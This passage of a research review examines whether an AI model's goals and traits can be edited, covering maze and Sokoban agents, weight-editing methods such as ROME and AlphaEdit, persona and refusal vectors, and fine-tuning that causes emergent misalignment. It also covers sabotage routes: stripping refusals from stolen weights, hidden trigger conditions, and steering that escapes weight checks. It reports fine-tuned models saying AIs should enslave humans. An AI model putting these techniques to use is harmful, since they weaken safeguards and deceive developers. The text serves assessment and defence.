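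People are an intermediate case. Wentworth listed tasks one person had done at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Someone who can do all this can clearly use the same problem-solving ability for different goals. The first critic doubted that anyone could retarget an adult by editing the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the edited person would pursue one goal far more single-mindedly than people normally do.

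The critic then asked which part of such a system decides what to search for next. Solving a large problem involves many smaller searches. For example, finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may involve finding one to Sacramento. Wentworth proposed changing only the "outermost call", the search that all the others serve, and leaving the rest free to set their own subgoals. The critic accepted that a trained system could have this structure, but still expected real ones to be more specialised. An editor would therefore have to find both the search and whatever chooses its top-level target.

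### The maze solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Using three distances, such as the distance to the cheese from the fork where the two routes split, they predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore behaved as though it had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

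About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values appeared wherever the cheese was. The researchers replaced these 11 grids with those from another maze where the cheese was in a different place. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. Grids from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move in 11%, so most of the effect came from the cheese's position.

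Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a chosen part of the maze. To measure how reliably this worked, Mini and colleagues averaged the per-step probability of walking straight to each square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a detour less than 3% of the time, so the edits influenced it without fully controlling it. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese outside those 11 channels.

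These edits may not have changed a goal. A mouse that goes left because it has been convinced the cheese is there still wants cheese. The 11 channels mostly encode where the cheese is, so a false value in them may be closer to a false belief than to a new goal. To change the goal, an editor would have to make the network look for something other than cheese.

Another experiment bears on whether someone could reverse a model's goal by flipping its sign. The researchers subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector didn't make it more likely to go for the cheese. A similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go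 there when added, but had no effect when subtracted. Applying the vectors at other strengths made no appreciable difference. Neither vector moved the network along a scale from pursuing its target to avoiding it.

All of these edits changed the network's activity, not its weights. But Mini and colleagues compared the cheese vector to a bias term, a fixed number that a layer adds to its result. Biases are weights, so somebody could make an edit permanent if it always added the same numbers. An edit that has to be recomputed for each maze would need more than a changed bias.

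### The Sokoban planners

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and the player has to plan ahead. Several groups have studied small networks that learned the game from rewards alone, without a hand-designed planning component.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, simple formulas trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. With these, the researchers could read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together these directions formed a plan that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the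 network's activity to make the agent take the long one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits in a network of 1.29 million weights, on much harder levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, showed that probes weren't necessary, because the plan could be read directly from particular channels of the network's memory.

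| What the researchers changed in the activity | How often the agent did as intended |
|---|---|
| The agent's route, in handmade levels (Bush and colleagues) | 90% to 99%, depending on the layer |
| A box's route, in handmade levels (Bush and colleagues) | 56% to 81%, depending on the layer |
| A box's direction, in hard levels (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | 49% |
| Which marked square to fill next, in hard levels (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | 5% |
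| The channels for box movements (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) | 86% |
| The channels for the very next move (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) | 99% or more |

In the handmade levels, random vectors of about the same size worked between 4% and 34% of the time on average. In the hard levels, the success rate rises from 49% to 82.5% if an edit counts as a success whenever at least one of the possible new directions works without obviously ruining the puzzle.

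The agent's moves were much easier to change than its choice of target. The probe for the next marked square was also less accurate than the one for box directions, which may partly explain the difference. Even the successful edits didn't change the agent's overall aim, because Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level, by the worse route. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually made a better one and followed that.

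The 2025 paper went further and interpreted the weights that make the plans. Some weights start a path next to each box and marked square, and others extend it one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and cancel it. Taufeeque and colleagues also made a permanent edit, multiplying the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. The original network failed on a zigzag level once it was larger than 15 × 15, while the edited one solved it up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the planning unstable. The edited network could plan further ahead, but it still planned to put boxes on marked squares.

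They also found that the network's preference for short routes is not stored as a separate value, so nobody could reverse it by flipping the sign of one number. Training had deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the network simply takes whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest because paths grow at a limited speed. When the researchers altered the starting activity so that a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 both had two squares left to complete, the network took the longer one.

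The marked squares are a more promising place to look. Eight channels mainly represent them, and some of the weights respond to their colour in the picture. An edit there might make the same planner push boxes onto a different kind of square, but none of these experiments tested this. The Sokoban networks are good evidence that training can produce a planner, but much weaker evidence that someone can give that planner a new goal.

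### Agents whose goals may be habits

Bush (2025) then tried a game with more possible goals in *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, also published as *Searching for Goals*. Bush trained a network of about 5 million weights to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game of survival, mining and crafting. Probes of the network's activity could predict which item the agent would gather next, but probes given only the game's screen data did just as well. The probes therefore gave no sign that the agent kept track of a goal beyond what the situation made obvious. Adding the first probes' vectors to the network's activity did not make the agent pursue other goals.

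Bush trained copies of the agent on twelve new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, with a penalty on large changes to the weights. Bush then copied only the most-changed weights back into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

Different rewards changed different sets of weights, which is evidence against a single compact store of goals. The sets overlapped most when the tasks were alike, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. When Bush copied in the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both. If it stored its goal in one place, the two should have competed. Bush thought the edits strengthened separate reflexes that the agent already had, and that it had no long-range planning to redirect. Most of the new rewards were for things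 that normal play had already taught the agent to do, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could give the agent an arbitrary goal.

Finding each set of weights took 50 million steps of extra training, or 5% of the billion steps in the original training. The edit changed few weights, but nobody could have worked it out without the extra training.

Another researcher tried to encourage a separate goal component by training a small agent on two alternating objectives. The agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid containing a blue key, a purple key and a third key of another colour. For about 246,000 steps it earned nearly a full point for the blue key and a tenth of a point for either of the others. The purple key then earned the higher reward for the same number of steps, and the two phases kept alternating. Nothing on the grid indicated which reward was in force, so the agent could adapt only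 through changes to its weights. Early in training, each phase was too short for the agent to learn either objective well, but later it switched within a single phase and typically earned between 0.9 and 0.95. The results were similar across ten random seeds.

The quick switching suggests that most of the network served both objectives and a smaller part determined which one the agent pursued. It doesn't show that the goal was stored in one place, because strengthening one habit and weakening another would produce the same pattern. The researcher hoped to transplant the "goal" part from the blue version into the purple one, and eventually to make the agent collect a colour it had never been trained on. At that stage, the researcher had trained the whole network but had not edited it.

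### Goals that arrive in the prompt

All these agents learned their goals during training, and the largest had 5 million weights. Language models are thousands of times larger and usually get their immediate aim from a prompt. According to the 2025 Sokoban paper, it is unresolved whether modern AI agents optimise a goal internally at all.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity in the experiment where it moved across a grid to a marked square. They found a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. The map was encoded non-linearly, so moving the activity along a single direction might not be enough to shift the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. As the model reasoned about what to do, its activity came to hold less information about the layout and more about the next move.

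This is some of the most direct evidence from 2026 about where a language-model agent keeps its goal. But because that goal came from the prompt, the model represented it only in its temporary activity, and someone could redirect the agent by changing the prompt, without finding that representation.

With a prompt, therefore, nobody has to do the hardest part of Wentworth's procedure, which is working out how the model encodes a goal, because the model translates the instruction itself. A prompt can already direct whatever planning ability the model has at a new target, and the obstacle to a harmful target is the model's disposition to refuse it. That disposition comes from the weights, as do the model's default aim and its tendency to put one person's instructions above another's.

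A harmful edit to a language model could, for example, weaken refusal or give the model a standing aim. Weakening refusal looks easier because the edit needn't contain a goal, since the next user can supply one in plain English. An edit that adds a standing aim has to specify that aim and make it hold up against prompts that ask for something else. How small an edit could weaken refusal depends on whether refusal corresponds to something like a single direction in the model's activity.

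The edit an attacker needs depends on who writes the prompts. A thief who runs a stolen copy writes them, so removing the model's refusals can be enough. A saboteur who alters the model on the developer's servers usually doesn't control what its users ask. To make the model work towards something no user requested, the saboteur has to give it a lasting goal or a hidden condition under which its behaviour changes.

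### What an assessor can look for

Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents, so the following tests are extrapolations from small networks. An explicit goal is written in the code, so an assessor can find it without an experiment by reading the model's design and the software around it. For example, if a program uses a language model to generate a hundred plans and keeps the one with the highest score, the scoring rule contains an explicit goal. Anyone who can edit that rule can redirect the system without changing the model's weights.

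| Test | Result if one part holds the target | Result if the goal is a bundle of habits |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model goals unlike those it trained on | It stays about as competent | Its performance drops sharply |
| Change the suspected target in its activity, in many different situations | It pursues the new target competently in nearly all of them | It changes course in a few, or stops working properly |
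| Fine-tune copies towards several unrelated goals | Much the same weights change each time | Different weights change, with more overlap between similar tasks |
| Combine the weight changes for two goals | The goals compete | The model pursues both |

The first test requires only using the model. If the model accepts goals through its input, a good result shows that its skills are easy to redirect, but not where the weights store a default goal. The other tests require access to the model's internals, and the last two also require the means to retrain it.

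Probes and edits to activity are easy to misread without controls. The assessor should compare each probe with one that sees only the model's input, since that comparison discredited the apparent goals in Craftax. The assessor should also compare edits with random changes of the same size and with changes that should make no difference, as with the maze grids that had the cheese in the same place. It also helps to stop the edit partway through a task. If the model then returns to its old course, as the Sokoban agents usually did, the edit changed a plan or a belief rather than the goal.

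Failing to find where a model's goal is stored is weak evidence that the goal is safe from small edits. Someone who relied only on the probes in Craftax would have concluded that the agent's goals couldn't be edited, but replacing as few as 500 weights could redirect it.

With a language model, the assessor should vary who gives the instruction and what it asks for. The test prompts should include an ordinary request, a harmful one, one with no goal, and one in which the operator and the user give conflicting goals. Running the same prompts before and after a suspected edit helps to show what changed. If the edited model accepts harmful requests but otherwise behaves as before, its refusals have weakened. If it tends towards the same outcome whatever the prompt asks for, it has probably acquired a persistent goal. A change that appears only under a hidden condition is harder to catch, because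 the comparison won't show it unless one of the prompts happens to meet that condition.

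## How much a direct edit to the weights can change

Most research on direct edits is about facts, because facts are easy to check. For example, after editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, researchers can ask it where the tower is. They know much less about changing a model's character this way, and even less about changing its goals.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a language model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. Then they scrambled the name, which often made the model miss the answer. In a third run, they kept the name scrambled but restored the original activity at one location in the network. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered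 the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at one location in a middle layer, where the model processes the end of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Much of the recovery came from a part of the layer called the feed-forward block. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a fixed function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W$. Meng and colleagues treated $W$ as a memory. The list of numbers that goes in, $k$, is a key that identifies the subject. The list that comes out, $v = Wk$, is a value that holds what the model recalls about it. To move the tower, they needed a new matrix $W'$ that returns a new value for the tower's key and nearly the old values for all other keys. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), uses

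$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

- $k_*$ is the tower's key, averaged over texts in which different random words come before the name.
- $v_*$ is the value that makes the model continue with "Rome". A computer search finds it, with a penalty for changing the model's idea of what kind of thing the tower is.
- $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value they want and the one the memory returns now.
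- $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, $C^{-1}$, tilts the change towards directions that other keys seldom use.
- The bottom of the fraction is a single number, which scales the change so that $W'k_*$ is exactly $v_*$.

An invented example with two-number keys and one-number values shows why $C$ matters. Let $W = (2, 3)$ and let the tower's key be $(1, 1)$, so the memory returns 5. Suppose the value for Rome is 9, and ordinary text mostly uses the first number of the key, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives $W' \approx (2.04, 6.96)$. The memory now returns 9 for the tower, and for another subject with the key $(1, 0)$ it returns 2.04 instead of 2. An edit that ignored $C$ would give $W' = (4, 5)$, which also returns 9 for the tower but doubles the other subject's value from 2 to 4.

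In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the real matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. The edit therefore consists of 20,480 numbers, about 41 kilobytes at two bytes each, and it can change all 67 million of the matrix's entries. It needs no training run, although the search for $v_*$ passes signals back through the model much as training does.

Bau Lab's project page, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describes an edit that makes GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a change that carries over to very different contexts. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* quotes an edited model that places the tower "right across from St Peter’s Basilica in Rome, Italy". The edit did not mention the basilica, so the model must have combined the false location with what it had already learned about Rome.

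Meng and colleagues tested ROME on a set of false statements called CounterFact. After each of 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It did so for 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the original prompts, but the correct answer had the higher probability for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

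The method edits one fact at a time and in only one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's famous landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The edited model also makes up consequences of the new fact. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

### Why the usual tests flatter an edit

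CounterFact scores compare the probabilities of the new answer and the original one. A model so damaged that it favoured either one at random would still score about 50%, and a model can pass without ever writing the new answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked edited models ordinary questions instead. They took questions that each model had got wrong and edited in the right answer, one edit at a time. Llama 2 7B, an open chat model, then answered an average of 38.5% correctly across six editing methods, compared with around 96% on the usual tests. With ROME, it answered 58.5% correctly.

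They also changed the test one step at a time to see where the difference came from, using 3,000 questions and another model, Llama 3 8B. The table shows their results for ROME. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| How the researchers tested the edit | Question alone | Question with task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| They feed in the correct answer piece by piece, and partial matches count | 98.5% | 93.0% |
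| The model has to build on its own words | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| Another AI model judges whether the answer is right | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| The edited model goes on until it stops by itself | 47.8% | 55.6% |

The last change made the biggest difference. In the other tests, the researchers cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid whatever the model would have written next. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, drifted off topic, or contradicted it. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Repetition alone suggests a damaged model more than a failed edit, but someone relying on the model would notice either.

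### Thousands of edits

Each fact edit disturbs the rest of the model slightly, and the disturbances add up. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a constraint to protect existing knowledge. If $K_0$ is a table of the keys of the facts to keep, they multiply the proposed change $\Delta$ by a matrix $P$ for which

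$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the two-number example, suppose every other key has a zero in second place. AlphaEdit would then change only the second entry of $W$, giving $(2, 7)$. The tower would return 9, and the subject with the key $(1, 0)$ would still return exactly 2. Real keys use nearly every direction a little, so AlphaEdit estimates $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treats the directions that those facts' keys hardly use as free to change. The protection is therefore approximate and may not extend to facts unlike those in the sample.

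After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 94.2% of reworded ones. With MEMIT, the figures were only 65.7% and 64.7%. But the score for similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so even the protected model did worse on about one such question in five.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores after 2,000 edits, then tested up to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B rated the new answer more likely than the old one only 49% of the time, which is about chance. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. GPT-J also dropped to 48% at 5,000 edits but recovered to 98% by 10,000. They could not explain the recovery and suspected a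 fault in the test. They also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, though they couldn't rule out faulty software.

The method failed almost completely on two newer open models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the block that AlphaEdit edits, which probably invalidates the method's formula. This gives designers little protection, because an attacker who knew the design could adapt the formula.

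Editing methods have since become better at making many changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 edits made one by one, while a single joint calculation could handle 10,000. They therefore devised a way to update the weights after each new fact that, in theory, gives the same result as making all the edits so far at once.

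Their mathematics helps to explain the difference. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the upper limit on the total change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits, $t$. For methods like AlphaEdit it grows as $1 + \log t$, and for the new method it doesn't grow. Going from 100 edits to 10,000 multiplies the first limit by 100 and the second by about 1.8. These limits assume that the keys and the corrections stay within a fixed size, which they no longer do when a model is close to collapse.

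After 10,000 edits with the new method, the open model Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the original CounterFact prompts. It still scored 70.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. When the CounterFact prompts were reworded, it gave the new answer only 49.0% of the time. That rate was 54.4% after 1,000 edits, so most of the weakness didn't come from accumulated damage. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, the model gave the new answer to 84.5% of reworded prompts after 10,000 edits.

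Researchers disagree about why repeated edits do so much harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, find that general abilities depend on the strongest directions of the weight matrices and that edits gradually disrupt these directions. Protecting them helped in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, instead attribute the harm to directions in which the model's activity is normally very weak. For example, an edit that adds 0.05 swamps activity that is usually about 0.01 but makes no difference where activity is usually about 100.

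Both accounts could be right, since one is about weights and the other about activity. But the account based on weak directions fits the older methods, MEMIT and ROME, better than it fits AlphaEdit. As edits built up, Ren and colleagues' measure of the disturbance closely tracked the loss of reliability for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but hardly at all for AlphaEdit (−0.20, not statistically significant).

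AlphaEdit also did worse in their practical tests than in the original ones. With the full ZsRE set edited into Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered 69.5% of the original questions and 55.5% of reworded ones with the new fact, but it scored 8.6% on questions that required it to use the fact, for instance by reasoning backwards from it. Edits to whole events, which involve several people and details at once, went worse than edits to single facts. Finding the relevant new fact and putting it in front of the question worked better than every method that changed the weights.

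The damage from thousands of edits hinders anyone who wants to rewrite much of what a model has learned, but not a saboteur who needs only one false fact about, say, which supplier to trust. Such an edit could redirect an agent's actions without changing its goal, as false cheese positions did in the maze network. But if the saboteur can also change the text that the developer puts in front of every conversation, Ren and colleagues' results suggest that adding a sentence there would work more reliably than editing the weights.

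### From facts to traits

A model can look up a fact by the name of its subject, but a trait such as flattery has no subject and may affect any sentence the model writes. Researchers therefore look for the trait as a direction in the model's activations.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), an announcement by the AI company of that name, describes an automated way to find one. The procedure starts from a written description of a trait and generates prompts that draw out opposite behaviour, such as flattering and plain-spoken answers. It then subtracts the average activity during answers without the trait from the average during answers with it:

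$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as grammar and subject matter, should mostly cancel, leaving the difference that goes with the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers choose the layer where the vector has the strongest effect, and steer the model by adding a multiple of it at each step of the answer:

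$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Anthropic used two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and focused on three traits it called evil, sycophancy and hallucination. It also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the evil vector made a model start talking about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent information. The announcement shows these effects in sample answers but doesn't give their size.

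*PERSONA* (2026) tested a similar technique by steering a model by different amounts and giving it a 44-question personality test each time. For most traits, the correlation between steering strength and test score was above 0.9. The exception was dependability, which levelled off, perhaps because the model's ordinary training had already pushed it close to the top of the scale. A correlation this high means that the score rises steadily as the steering gets stronger, but the total rise could still be small. The test also measures how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves in a long task.

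*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that persona vectors change behaviour in almost all contexts, but language is one limit on this. Anthropic had earlier linked the usual helpful, professional character of chat models to a single direction, the *assistant axis*. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a direction for this character separately in many languages and compared each with the English one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little. The vectors in the second group were also only about half as long. Adding the English vector while the model was writing in one of these languages would, on average, give only 71% of the push along that language's own direction.

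### Steering and permanent change

Steering adds a vector to the model's activity and leaves its weights unchanged, so it lasts only while the software around the model keeps adding the vector. A thief who copied only the weights wouldn't get the vector but could compute a new one. A saboteur who could change the software on the developer's servers could steer the model without editing its weights. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would not reveal this, so the developer has to check the software too.

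Someone can make a fixed vector permanent by adding it to the network as a bias term, as they could with the cheese vector in the maze network. The change would then apply with the same strength to every user and every word, even where it didn't suit the task. It would probably also have the side effects of steering. After Anthropic trained models on data that gave them bad traits, steering against those traits weakened the traits but also lowered the models' MMLU scores. These experiments added the vectors either during use or during training, so they don't measure how well a trait would last if someone wrote it directly into the weights.

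Refusal is the trait most worth changing for a thief. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in many open chat models depended on one direction in the model's activity.

Later work complicates this picture. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model can't do the task. Each kind had its own direction, but the directions shared a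 core, and steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, including how often it refused when it shouldn't have.

The shared core means that refusal is still a fairly compact target for an attacker. The separate representation of harmfulness could help a defender, because a monitor that reads the model's internal activity might notice harmful requests even after someone has weakened refusal, as long as the model is still running on the developer's servers.

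### Errors in memory

A computer stores weights in memory as bits, and a fault or an attacker can flip some of them. The effect depends on the bit's position within the weight. In the common 16-bit format BF16, flipping one bit can change a weight of 0.5 to about 0.504, to −0.5, or to roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A weight that large can overwhelm everything the model computes from it, so a few flips can ruin a model. Setting a handful of crucial weights to zero did similar damage to OLMo-1B, reducing it to guessing.

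Giving the model a coherent new aim is a very different task. An attacker who could only flip bits couldn't use ROME's compact formula and would have to make the same edit one stored number at a time, changing up to 67 million numbers in GPT-J's matrix. Changing 500 weights was enough to redirect Bush's game-playing agent, which is closer to what a patient attacker might manage, but Bush found those weights only by retraining.

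Random changes spread over many weights also tend to either damage the model generally or have very little effect. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) added random noise to Qwen 2.5 7B as a comparison for real edits. Noise of about the same size as an edit lowered the MMLU score only from 62.75% to 62.5%. The strongest noise lowered it to 37.25%, compared with 25% for guessing.

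Error-correcting memory repairs many single-bit flips, and a developer can find lasting ones by regularly comparing the weights in use with a trusted copy. The same comparison would reveal a deliberate edit unless the saboteur could also change the trusted copy.

### Testing a claim that an edit worked

Anyone who claims a successful edit should report the unedited model's score as well as a comparison with random changes. In Ren and colleagues' tests of a reasoning model, the unedited model scored 15.5% on unrelated questions, and the model edited with AlphaEdit scored 8%. A reader who saw only the second score might think the edit had destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to answer those questions, when it had cut the score by about half.

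The edit should then hold when the tester rewords the request, adds instructions, or places the request in the middle of a longer conversation. The tester should let the model write its own answer and decide when to stop, because about half of ROME's apparent success in Yang and colleagues' experiment disappeared under those conditions. If the model instead chooses between two answers, the tester should compare its score with the 50% expected from guessing.

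An edit is more likely to fail in a long task than on a single question. Ren and colleagues found that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next word and then reason its way back to the old fact. Sometimes it invented a plausible explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one. A tester should therefore run the model through whole tasks, including ones where it has to use the edited fact or trait several steps after it first comes up. If the edit is meant to work everywhere, the tests should also cover other languages, unfamiliar tools, and documents that contradict the edit.

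An edited model needs to be tested on more than the edit itself. Anand made 1,000 edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using their published settings apart from a smaller sample of existing knowledge. Qwen 2.5 7B edited with AlphaEdit and Mistral 7B, another open model, edited with MEMIT both fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU, even though the usual measure of edit success stayed at 100%. By contrast, others have had good results from AlphaEdit at 2,000 edits, including Suresh and Hariharan on a smaller Qwen model. The outcome seems to depend on details such as the model, the number of edits in each batch and the sample of knowledge to protect, so an assessor can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

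MMLU can miss damage too. MEMIT edits lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only about two points. But when Anand tested the model with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for each question, the edits reduced its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.4%. They had made it worse at choosing between conflicting sources, even on facts that nobody had edited. Refusals also need their own test. Suresh and Hariharan found that after about 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous.

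An edit can fail these tests and still be useful to an attacker. A false fact may do harm even if the model repeats it for only half the wordings of a question, and a thief who wants a model without refusals may not mind if it becomes slightly worse at maths. An edit that fails is weaker than its makers claim, but the model may still be easy to sabotage.

### Has a direct edit ever installed a goal?

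None of these direct edits gave a capable language model a new long-term goal. The closest attempt is *CounterMoral* (2026), which applied fact-editing methods to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, with a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B. Its version of ROME targets the phrase that describes an action instead of a subject like the Eiffel Tower. A successful edit would change whether the model calls the action wrong, but not necessarily how the model acts. Neither model is capable enough to pursue much over a long period.

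A goal is harder to edit with these methods than a fact. A lasting goal has to affect what the model does even when nobody mentions it, so no single name can serve as the key. A persona vector avoids this problem by acting on every word, but it always pushes in the same direction, while pursuing a goal requires different actions in different situations.

These are reasons to expect that editing a model's goal would be difficult, but they don't show that it's impossible. Hardly any of the experiments tried to change what a model values, and somebody may have published a successful goal edit elsewhere. A convincing demonstration would have to go further than these experiments did. The tester would edit the weights without training, then give the model ordinary tasks that never mention the new goal. The model would have to pursue that goal anyway, find another route when the tester blocked the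 obvious one, and do its other work about as well as before.

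## How much retraining it takes to change what a model pursues

If nobody can write a new goal into a network directly, an attacker has to train the model towards one. This takes less work than training a model from scratch, which requires months and a great many computers, because the finished model already has its abilities. The amount of retraining depends on what the attacker would settle for. Ten examples can be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and a few thousand can make it broadly malicious. Even developers can't yet reliably give a model a precise set of values that it applies everywhere.

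### Six thousand examples of insecure code

The best-known evidence came from an accidental discovery in early 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each task paired an ordinary request with insecure code, given without a warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology.

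The researchers called this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers excluded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%. The 20% figure for GPT-4o is somewhat high because the researchers had picked those eight questions for producing interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

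In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for teaching purposes, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code. Models trained to comply with harmful requests weren't malicious in general, while the insecure-code models were, but usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Broad malice and the loss of refusals are therefore separate changes. A saboteur might need only the first, while a thief would mostly want the second.

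The change can be very compact. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in 2025 with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter usually takes only some tens of kilobytes. Turner's team also got the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with 14 billion parameters they reached 40% misaligned answers while 99% of answers stayed coherent. Training can be short, too. Schreiber and Goldstein used much larger adapters, and each of their runs took 43 steps to go through 5,400 examples once. So this kind of edit can take little data to specify and fairly little compute to produce. The closeness argument depends on both properties, and none of the direct edits to facts could offer them for a whole character.

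The training examples can look harmless. Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiments, described a later one in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Evans's team trained a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and composer, which together fitted Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the examples contained no politics.

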